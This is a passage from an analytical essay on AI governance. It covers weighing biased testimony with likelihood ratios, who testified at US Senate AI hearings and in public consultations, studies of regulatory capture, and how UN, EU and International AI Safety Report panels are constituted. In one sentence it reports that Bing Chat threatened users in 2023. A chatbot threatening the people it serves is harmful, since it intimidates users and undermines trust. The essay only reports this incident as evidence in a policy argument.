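Goldman uses a standard rule from probability theory to work out how far testimony should change a listener's belief. A panel member divides the probability that the witness would make the statement if it were true by the probability that the witness would make it if it were false. She then multiplies her original odds that the statement is true by this likelihood ratio to get her new odds.

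Suppose the panel member starts out 30% confident that AI poses a serious risk to the grid. In 100 situations like this one, the risk would be serious in 30 and not serious in 70. A disinterested expert would say "serious" in 80% of the 30, which is 24, and in 20% of the 70, which is 14. He would therefore be right in 24 of the 38 cases where he says "serious", so hearing him say it should raise her confidence to 63%. The table applies the same arithmetic to other witnesses. All the probabilities are illustrative.

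| Witness and statement | Chance of saying it if the risk is serious | Chance of saying it if not | Belief afterwards, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert: "serious" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| Executive: "not serious" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Executive: "serious", against the company's interest | 0.4 | 0.1 | 63% |
| Executive: "serious", when the warning also helps the company | 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% |
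| Critic who would nearly always warn: "serious" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |

The executive's reassurance still counts for something, because even a biased executive is more likely to reassure people when there is nothing to worry about. The critic's warning counts for little, however honest or clever she is, because she would probably have given it anyway. If she examined the substation test and said that the risk was not serious, the member's belief that it is serious should fall from 30% to 12.5%, much further than the executive's reassurance could lower it.

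Myers (1998) makes an older political science argument based on this idea in *When biased advice is a good thing*. Following a 1985 model by Randall Calvert, he argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can tell a leader something that a neutral adviser can't. With a slight change to the table, an executive's warning would deserve more weight than the disinterested expert's. If the executive would warn only 5% of the time when the risk isn't serious, his warning should raise belief that it is serious to 77%. But he warns in only 40% of the cases where the risk is real, so the panel will often wait for a warning he never gives.

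### Is an AI company's warning against its interest?

In the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* lets American judges admit an absent person's out-of-court statement if it was so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. Speaking against her own interests is a reason to think the speaker is sincere, but a weaker reason to think she is right, since a sincere engineer can be wrong about a power grid.

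Judges also look at the circumstances in which a statement was made. In 1981 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the committee that drafted the rule, which warned that a prisoner who admits guilt and names an accomplice may just want to curry favour with the authorities. An executive who shares his fears with senators who are already frightened might have a similar motive.

Some suspicions about AI are more specific. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings advertise how powerful the technology is. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes two others, that the companies want to distract people from present harms and that they want rules only a few large firms can satisfy. He thinks all three are clearly false. His evidence is that experts without company ties are just as worried,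 and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

If Serazio is right, an executive's warning belongs in the 42% row, and if Alexander is right, it may belong in the 63% row. Alexander's point about timing shows that the companies' present interests can't be the original cause of the warnings. But someone who has given the same warning for fifteen years, whatever the models of the day could do, starts to resemble the critic who would nearly always warn. The panel learns more from a change in a witness's view, for example if he used to think the danger was decades away and now cites a test from last month.

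Most testimony mixes statements that go against the witness's interest with statements that serve it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to assess each remark separately, and a panel could do the same. If an executive says, "Our model helped three amateurs into a substation network, so only licensed companies should build such models," the admission about the test is against his interest. The licensing proposal may strongly serve his interest, and the admission doesn't make it more credible.

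The same approach works for critics. Jacob Coxon made a real sacrifice by giving up his job at Anthropic, but Izaguirre describes him as little known until then and now a leading voice for regulation. Coxon told the New York council that AI could have tremendous upsides. That concession deserves more weight from him than the same words would from the company staff who testified that day.

### Where the probabilities come from

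The rule's weakness is that the listener has to guess the probabilities. Nobody has records of how often AI executives warn when a risk is real and when it isn't. Suppose the member guessed a 0.1 chance that an executive would warn against interest when the risk isn't real. If she raises that to 0.2, the 63% falls to 46%, and she could defend either guess. Asking the witness to supply the ratio doesn't help much. Two researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, have argued that forensic experts who present likelihood ratios in court risk letting personal preference into their testimony.

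A prejudiced listener can choose estimates that fit his prejudice. Suppose the disinterested expert is a woman, and a panel member assumes that women raise false alarms. He puts her chance of saying "serious" when the risk isn't serious at 0.4, although the evidence about her supports 0.2. He will also arrive at 46%, a credibility deficit of 17 points, and he can show the calculation that produced it.

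Pettigrew describes a subtler case. Messy evidence may permit a range of responses, such as anything from 80% to 90% confidence in a stranger's directions. A man who is 81% confident whenever a woman gives him directions and 89% confident whenever a man does always stays within that range, yet he treats the women unjustly. The permissible range on AI risk is probably very wide, so this kind of injustice could be common, and nobody could prove it from a single judgement. Colleagues might spot the pattern if panel members wrote down how confident they were in each witness's claims.

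Pettigrew also points out that prejudice can enter through the starting belief. He thinks the jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* might have convicted Tom Robinson even if they had judged his honesty like any other defendant's, because they already thought the crime likely and Robinson's innocent account of the friendship unlikely. The same problem can arise without prejudice. A panel member who thinks losing control of AI is an absurd idea, and gives it a 2% chance, will reach only 7.5% after hearing the disinterested expert, even if he judges the testimony fairly.

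Witnesses may also share a source. If two disinterested experts say "serious" after examining the question separately, the member should raise her estimate from 30% to 87%. If one is only repeating the other, she should stop at 63%. Goldman proves that even someone who echoes a colleague only 80% of the time adds nothing if he is just as likely to do so when the colleague is wrong. He does add something if he has evidence of his own or has checked his colleague's reasons for mistakes. So five experts who cite the engineer's substation test count roughly as one, while a sixth who repeated the test with defenders on the network should count separately. A panel shouldn't treat the three chief executives' calls for a slowdown after Coxon's resignation as independent warnings.

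### Keeping interested witnesses out, or making them disclose

A panel member who could correctly judge how likely a witness was to say something if it were true, and how likely if it were false, would have little reason to refuse to hear anybody. If the two probabilities were equal, she would keep her existing belief and lose only time. The case for excluding interested witnesses therefore depends mostly on listeners misjudging these probabilities, and there is good reason to think they do. Casper and colleagues describe how companies fighting rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate promoted biased science and then said there wasn't enough evidence to act. A member who doesn't know this tactic may hear "we need more research" as scientific caution.

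The argument against excluding company witnesses is that the companies have the data. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened them. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, and keeping its staff off a panel would not have produced one. Excluding everyone with a stake would also remove critics whose salaries depend on a campaign, and might leave few knowledgeable people.

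Hearing the companies doesn't guarantee that they reveal much. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, modelled witnesses who supply verifiable information to a decision maker. A sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competing witnesses, because she can treat a gap in a witness's evidence as bad news. Most governments are less informed about AI, and for them competition between witnesses isn't generally enough, although it helps if the witnesses' interests are sufficiently opposed.

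*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that inviting a critic to balance each executive can leave a panel worse informed than if it had heard only one side. In the paper's model, witnesses can stay silent but can't lie, and silence is ambiguous because a witness may really know nothing. If hiding evidence is costly, adding a witness makes the others reveal more. A company that hides bad test results expects the critic's evidence to pull the panel back towards the truth, so it gains less by hiding them. If disclosure is costly, perhaps because it exposes trade secrets, adding a witness makes the others reveal less. A company with fairly good results can save the expense and let other people's evidence improve the panel's opinion. This is a theoretical result, and real companies can mislead as well as stay silent, but it suggests that penalties for concealment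 matter more than a balanced witness list. Kartik and colleagues mention that the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

Penalties work only if the evidence exists. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later be used against them, so a company may truthfully tell a panel that the documents it demands don't exist. They want governments to require risk assessments and incident reports, and to protect whistleblowers. In response to the objection that this would burden developers, they point out that the leading companies have already promised to do some of it.

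How biased the witness is also matters. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser who knows less, a biased one who knows more, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the loyal one, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the informed adviser.

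Much of the dispute over exclusion goes away if a convener separates giving evidence from judging it. A panel can compel the company to hand over the substation results, question the executive who brings them, and still keep him out of the room when members vote and draft. The same rule would also let a critic whose organisation campaigns for a ban testify but not vote or draft.

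## Who speaks in AI hearings and consultations

Letting interested witnesses testify but not vote helps only those who are invited. Among invitations to testify on AI, we know most about those to the 21 witnesses at the US Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings, held from May 2023 to September 2024. The hearings began with general rules for AI and later turned to journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Leach concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but this is true only on a generous count of industry representatives.

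### Who testified

Leach gives 21 witnesses when she describes her method, but her results describe industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants". Her appendix lists 21 names, so 21 is right. Eight of the witnesses are labelled only "tech industry" and came from OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Nvidia, Microsoft and three small companies that work on synthetic media. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus have the industry label alongside an academic or research one, which makes eleven. Counting two people who had left the industry, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and former OpenAI engineer William Saunders, makes thirteen. None of these totals is ten, and no selection of whole hearings adds up to sixteen witnesses, so "ten of sixteen" may come from an earlier draft.

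Leach's proportion of ten in sixteen (62.5%) holds if former insiders count as industry, which gives thirteen of 21 (62%). Excluding them gives 38%. The stricter count seems better for judging testimony, because Saunders and Toner no longer spoke for a company, and counting them as industry groups technical critics with Sam Altman.

Even the strict count combines people with opposite interests. Reality Defender sells software that detects deepfakes, so its chief executive gains if senators worry about deepfakes, whereas a company whose model can produce them would probably prefer that senators didn't. Three more witnesses represented media companies or their trade associations, and publishers have a commercial dispute with AI developers over the use of their articles. Altogether, eleven of the 21 witnesses spoke for businesses, but those businesses wanted different things from the Senate.

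Congress usually hears a different mix. In the records Ban and colleagues compiled for 1960 to 2018, federal officials supplied a quarter of witnesses, the largest share. Businesses and their associations supplied about 17%, and universities and think tanks about 8%. The AI hearings had no federal official, no trade unionist and nobody who appeared simply as a citizen. The only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state. This comparison is rough, because officials dominate hearings on defence and foreign affairs, while business witnesses are more common at committees that deal with industry.

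Without testimony from officials, the senators probably missed some technical detail. Ban and colleagues searched House transcripts for vocabulary typical of analytical statements, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could refute. Officials and researchers used it most, and individual citizens and religious groups least. The gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and the method doesn't distinguish true analytical claims from false ones. But an agency official could at least have told the senators what the government had tested.

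Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s, so each witness's place matters more. The committee chair chooses most of the witnesses, although since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own on at least one day of a hearing.

### What the senators repeated

Leach's best evidence that senators took up Altman's claims is still Richard Blumenthal's remark about curing cancer, which dropped Altman's caveat. She finds similar optimism in other senators. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called AI's positive potential enormous and mentioned software written from a sketch on a napkin and new drugs. Cory Booker said technology and innovation had made the present the best time to be alive.

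In several of Leach's other examples, the senator made the claim before the witness did, so can't have taken it from that witness. She quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and then Booker, who "invokes the same metaphor". But Booker used it at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. She also writes that senators took up the link between AI and American values after industry representatives had laid it out. Her example is Chris Coons, who worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party. But Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, the executive she quotes against the "Chinese model approach", didn't testify until the fifth.

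Senators may still have absorbed these ideas from companies, which also talk to them in private and through the press. But the quotations fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that senators and executives were using the same common phrases. The cancer example could still show influence because Altman spoke first, but plenty of people were saying such things about AI in 2023, and Blumenthal could have heard them anywhere. Before giving his list, Blumenthal said "we haven't really talked about them much", which suggests that the hearing had mostly been about dangers.

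Leach read the transcripts looking for dominant ideas about AI, especially ones that reflect the industry's view of the public interest. She is open about her critical position and treats the term AI itself as a marketing device. Anyone can check her quotations against the public transcripts, but her opinions may have affected which passages she noticed, and she reports no second coder who might have noticed others.

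Leach's three themes are AI's benefits, its inevitability and national competition. None of them concerns danger, although several witnesses warned of it. Dario Amodei, for instance, told the second hearing that within a few years AI might help many more people to carry out biological attacks. Leach's study therefore can't show whether senators dropped caveats from warnings as readily as from promises. Researchers could test this fairly easily by listing every qualified claim in the six transcripts and having two coders who don't know the hypothesis mark whether senators kept the qualification each time they repeated the claim.

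### Behind closed doors

Researchers can criticise the public hearings because transcripts exist. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues also held nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the press and public and had more than 150 invited participants. The first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with trade union and civil-rights leaders. Its guest list was broader in one respect than that of the public hearings, where no union appeared.

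The format gave senators little chance to test what they heard. Schumer moderated the first forum, and Elizabeth Warren complained that other senators could not ask questions. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, stayed away and asked why Congress would take advice from monopolists in private. Afterwards Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, a question to which supporters of a licensing agency and supporters of a light voluntary code could both answer yes.

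The organisers published many of the participants' written statements, but without a transcript outsiders cannot tell whether a critic challenged an executive's claim or how the executive replied. In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI. A group of civil-society organisations responded with a rival report, in which they accused the roadmap of favouring industry. The lack of a transcript also makes it hard to tell which claims the forums strengthened and which the senators already believed.

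A closed session suits a witness bound by a confidentiality agreement if the committee questions her closely and keeps a record it can later release in part. But the forums were designed more for general discussion.

### Who writes in

People can respond to a consultation without an invitation. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three consultations: a US request for comment on AI models whose weights anyone can download, an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI and a Colombian roadmap for ethical AI. The table shows who responded to them alongside who testified in Congress. For the Senate's AI hearings, it uses the first label Leach gave each witness. Rows don't add up to 100% because the table leaves out governments and a few smaller groups.

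| Setting | Number | Business | Universities and research | Civil society | Individuals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All congressional hearings, 1960–2018 | 755,540 | 17% | 8% | 19% | 3% | Ban and colleagues |
| Senate AI hearings, 2023–24 | 21 | 52% | 38% | 0% | 0% | Leach |
| US consultation, 2024 | 326 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 74% | Aaronson and Moreno |
| Australian consultation, 2023 | 447 | 30% | 15% | 14% | 36% | Aaronson and Moreno |
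| Colombian consultation, 2024 | 73 | 25% | 58% | 4% | 1% | Aaronson and Moreno |

Opening a consultation to everyone clearly changes who takes part, at least in the United States and Australia. Colombia's form asked people for their sector and expertise, so a professor who wrote in a private capacity may be listed under universities. All three consultations drew very few responses. Australia received the most, 510 including confidential ones, and none of the three governments advertised its consultation widely.

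Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries were not really listening, because the governments gave little evidence of having used the comments they received. But officials can use a comment without saying so, so this is better evidence that they explained themselves poorly than that they ignored the comments. Australia also held ministerial roundtables and a town hall, and published how many people attended but not who they were. For those events, as for the Insight Forums, outsiders can't compare who spoke with what the government then said.

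### Citations in comments on AI

Companies could also dominate an open consultation by submitting large amounts of technical material. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where well-resourced participants submit so much of it that they gain an advantage over everyone else. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them.

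In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined citations in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. They extracted the citations with a language model, checked its output against comments they had coded by hand, and compared commenters while holding comment length constant. Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. Civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many and universities 2.4 times as many. The gap was much wider for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate.

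So companies did not overwhelm the agencies with references, and Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. As they say, the result conflicts with companies' calls for evidence-based policy. But it is weaker evidence against information capture than it looks, because Wagner's worry is about volume, and holding length constant removes much of the volume from the comparison. Business also submitted more comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664. A company that files a very long comment in every docket may still supply more material in total than a university that files one short, well-referenced letter.

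Counting citations also undervalues some of the most useful evidence. If the company in the substation example published its test results on its own website, the method would probably class them as a website, along with blog posts and news stories. If an engineer described unpublished results in the comment itself, there would be no citation to count. A comment that cites ten papers its author has misread would still score well. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine what each citation was for.

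The paper calls civil-society groups "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options open to a decision maker, because these groups cite every type of source more often than companies do. But a campaigner can cite research, statutes and government reports that all support the same policy. Judging whether the groups widened the options would require reading their arguments, and the paper doesn't record which options each comment supported.

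Over half of the 779 commenters cited work by their own organisation at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An agency that wanted to discount commenters' citations of their own work would therefore do better to check each organisation than to apply a rule to companies. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which no journal had yet reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, but the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

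All of this measures the evidence supplied to governments. We don't know whether any official read the citations, believed them or had already seen the papers. Tran and colleagues couldn't test the effect on regulation because many of the requests for information haven't led to regulation.

Their sample also contains few ordinary people. They left out PDF comments shorter than two pages, reasoning that these rarely contain much substance, and about four-fifths of the 10,452 comments they removed this way came from individuals. They also removed near-duplicates. In one pair they print, an animation artist and a small business owner complain, in almost the same words, that AI companies took their work without consent or payment. Deleting one of these makes sense in a study of citations, but a legislator who wants to know how many people are angry would count both.

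### Whether comments change rules

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether business has disproportionate influence on American rulemaking. Early studies found little evidence that it did. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from business, but not from others, influenced final rules. This year Alexander Love reported that, across 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited came with no change to the binding text. As Tran and colleagues summarise Love's argument, agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, because a full record helps them defend the rule in court. So an agency that discusses a company's comment at length may not agree with it.

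In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging picture from 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies. They used language models to match claims in comments with individual provisions of the rules. Agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to new ones. They paraphrased another 12% and 32%, respectively. People checked a sample of 70 comments that had been labeled as direct uptake and confirmed 80% of the labels.

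These percentages leave out the provisions that agencies didn't alter. In the dockets that Spangher and colleagues could compare, agencies kept more than six provisions unchanged for every one they modified. Shared wording also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. A commenter and an official may both have borrowed a phrase from an existing standard, or the agency may already have been planning the change.

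In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined whether a requirement is more likely to change when people comment on it. They traced 12,243 requirements, such as deadlines and emission limits, from proposal to final rule in 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. But controversial rules may both attract more comments and change more, which could explain the whole difference. When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, the effect was smaller, and the data were consistent with no effect.

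Most revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on. Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement also made little difference. The agency revised 68% of requirements with at least one supporter and 62% of those with at least one opponent. Fan and Yao suspect that the inequality arises earlier, because some groups lack the staff and knowledge to work out which line of a 200-page proposal will affect them. Their method may have missed some relevant comments, so they probably overestimate the share of revisions made without any comment, but the error would have to be large for comments to have driven most changes.

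The kind of request seems to matter more than the number of people making it. *When Will They Listen?*, an analysis of rules with a large economic impact, reports that agencies made some change on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a different policy. Objections to a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. For someone who wants a panel to take the grid claim seriously, this suggests asking for a specific amendment, such as "test with defenders on the network", rather than general recognition of danger.

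Software may soon have some influence over which comments get noticed. Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments. When they asked language models to criticise proposed rules, most models' criticisms were closer to those of government and industry commenters than to those of labour unions. They didn't test models on sorting other people's comments, so we don't know whether the same skew appears in that task. An agency could check by having staff read a random sample of the comments the software ranked as unimportant.

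### Is it capture?

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025 after inviting letters from the public. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen et al., 2026) compared the topics in the letters with those in the plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect their lives, while other groups were more concerned with how to develop it. The plan mainly reflects topics that private companies raised, such as security and development, and gives less space to individuals' concerns.

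But an administration that already wanted faster AI development would have produced much the same plan without reading any of the letters. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching one group's preferences doesn't by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, quote a looser definition, under which an agency is captured if it consistently adopts policies that regulated companies favour. A government that sincerely agrees with companies would count as captured under that definition, which may be reasonable if the worry is about outcomes. But the definition doesn't much help a convener who wants to know whether the witness list or the rules of procedure made the difference.

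Birhane and colleagues catalogued 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The results depend heavily on which articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their disagreements they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanism in common for 35. The researchers say they don't measure how much capture occurs, so the 249 instances show the range of tactics in the news rather than how common they are.

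The list includes both hyping a technology and playing down its risks. Either can mislead a panel, but an executive who exaggerates what his model can do may raise the panel's estimate of the danger to the grid, while one who plays down the risks will lower it. A total that combines the two doesn't show whether a panel is likely to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Press coverage can influence whom senators believe before a hearing begins. In one analysis of the *New York Times*, 67% of quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. Reporters also tended to call industry insiders "experts" and civil-society representatives "sceptics". A senator who has read such coverage may start out giving industry witnesses too much credibility and civil-society witnesses too little, and the hearing transcript would not show this.

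Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which questions governments take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Nine named information management, and seven named what the researchers call cultural capture through status, roughly meaning that officials adopt a view because they admire the people who hold it. The experts mainly feared that AI would end up with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions from 2024, and 17 interviews can't show how well each method works. Still, the experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, and counting witnesses or citations will miss it because someone has already chosen the question before the hearing or consultation begins.

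Fan and Yao could track individual requirements because American agencies have to publish a proposed rule before the final one. Hearings produce no draft, and neither did the consultation on the AI Action Plan, so there is no earlier version to compare with the result. If a government published its provisional view of AI risk before inviting evidence, outsiders could see which claims had changed that view, and the government would have to explain any change that nobody had asked for.

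## How government AI panels are appointed and write their reports

After a hearing, politicians draw their own conclusions from the testimony. A standing panel writes its own report, so how a claim about AI risk is treated depends less on how a witness performs and more on who appoints the members and who controls the text. The table compares five bodies that advise governments on AI. Two are EU bodies, a scientific panel and an advisory forum, both created under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating AI. The last, the US president's science council, covers all of science and technology.

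| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | EU advisory forum | US president's science council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Open call; Secretary-General proposes 40 names | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate reviewers | Experts apply | Stakeholders apply | White House |
| Who appoints | General Assembly | UK government chose the chair | European Commission | European Commission | President |
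| Company members | 4 of 40 at large US technology firms, 7 of 40 with other firms | None of 33 writers; 18 companies review | None from AI providers | Commercial and non-commercial interests in balance | Mostly technology executives and investors |
| Conflict rule | Members disclose interests to the UN | Text lists writers' affiliations | Public declaration of interests | Members come as interested parties | Federal ethics and advisory committee law |
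| Who drafts | Members, with UN University staff | Chair and writing team | Members | Members | Members |
| How dissent appears | Notice that no member need endorse every point | Writers adopt reviewers' comments "where appropriate" | AI Act sets no rule | AI Act sets no rule | Minutes of meetings |
| What comes out | Yearly report and short briefs | Yearly report | Advice and alerts to the Commission | Opinions and a yearly activity report | Advice to the president |

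### Balance by nation, by expertise or by interest

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries answered the UN's open call in autumn 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the US delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint has some merit, because criteria such as "outstanding expertise" don't show how reviewers narrowed over 2,600 candidates to 40.

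To balance the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. The 40 members come from 37 countries, but the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* suggest that their workplaces are more concentrated. Only two members count as American, yet six work at American universities and four more at American companies. The Latvian and Senegalese members both teach at Princeton, and the Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon. If people who work together come to see the world alike, as Elizabeth Anderson argued, limiting how many members share a nationality only partly balances the panel.

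Balancing members by nationality probably still brings in claims that other panels would miss. The United Nations panel's preliminary report describes translation software turning "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One panel member is Ethiopian, though readers can't tell who proposed the passage.

The cap on affiliations stops any one company from dominating the panel, but companies could still dominate it collectively. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members, or 10% of the panel, whose main jobs are at big US technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). The biographies also list a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank that makes the GigaChat models, and the heads or founders of two smaller firms. Including these three raises the share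 to 17.5%. At least three academics have also founded AI firms or are partners in them, and counting them brings the share to at least a quarter. The 10% figure seems the most useful for judging claims about the most advanced models, since a professor with a small consultancy has little stake in whether the panel thinks those models are dangerous. The consultancy might matter more for claims about how quickly hospitals should adopt AI.

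The *International AI Safety Report* selects for expertise. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, none of whom has an AI developer as their listed affiliation. Most come from universities and research institutes, and a good number from think tanks that work on AI risk. Eighteen companies commented on a draft, as did about thirty groups listed under civil society, including NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Five of the other civil society groups, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had someone on the writing team. So some organisations whose work depends on AI risk mattering could both write and review the text, while companies could only review it. This is defensible if the bigger danger is a company editing the findings about its own products, but it gives an executive who thinks the risks are overstated less chance of changing the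 text than a technical critic who thinks they are understated.

The EU puts scientists and interested parties on separate bodies, which comes close to letting interested parties give evidence without judging it. The AI Act allows up to 60 experts on its scientific panel. Each must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish a declaration of interests. Companies, start-ups, civil-society groups and academics sit together on the advisory forum, where the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests.

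On paper, the Act gives the panel a way to get the company data that independent scientists are often said to lack. When the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model itself. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. If a panel member heard about the ten volunteers and the replica substation, for example, the Commission could ask the company for the test logs. The engineer who ran the test might have trouble joining the panel, though, because she would presumably not count as independent if she still held shares in her old employer.

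A president who picks his own council doesn't have to balance its membership unless the law requires it. The members the White House named in March 2026 include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. They know a great deal about building AI and, as competitors, won't agree on everything, but all three companies gain when governments and businesses spend more on AI.

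### One chair's text or a negotiated one

Governments disagreed over how closely they should be tied to the UN panel. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the bloc wanted a limited link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Rich countries refused any such link. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The General Assembly instead passed a vague resolution that left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write its rules of procedure.

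The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an example of what the developing countries were asking for. Its member governments set its rules, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is a major advantage, because a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. But an assessment takes six or seven years, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UN's AI panel produced its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting, after one three-day gathering and more than 60 video calls. An AI model's abilities can change between drafts, so a report that took six years would be of no use.

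A report with a single chair is also quick, because the chair can decide the wording alone. Forty authors who need broad agreement will tend to settle on a sentence they can all tolerate, and the easiest way to get one is to make it vaguer. A chair with the final say can keep "three of ten volunteers, on an undefended replica" even if a reviewer from an AI company dislikes it. The weakness is that the report then depends on how well the chair and his team weigh the evidence. Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* can at least hold its chair responsible, although the disclaimer makes this harder than it should be, because it gives him ultimate responsibility for a text that need not represent his own views.

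Either AI body could attach dissenting comments to its text, as the IPCC's working groups do. This would be easier for a chair, who could include the minority's view without the majority's permission.

Negotiation can also change a claim through its definitions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the UN panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The EU's AI Act calls it a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. In the UN definition, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of anyone designing them. Salvaggio thinks that policies built on this definition will overlook the people responsible. He may be making too much of one paragraph, since he also quotes the panel's statement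 that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But lawmakers do borrow definitions from documents like this, and they are less likely to borrow that statement, which is a bullet point on page 38.

The two reports on AI risk are less independent than they look, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of his senior advisers on the former, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are members of the latter. The UN text repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report* and adopts its idea of an "evidence dilemma", meaning that governments must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. Officials who find this argument in both reports therefore have roughly one source for it.

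### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the UN released the preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not established the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but say it gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of individual members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture.

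The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so once appointed. It doesn't require the UN to share these disclosures with anyone else. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

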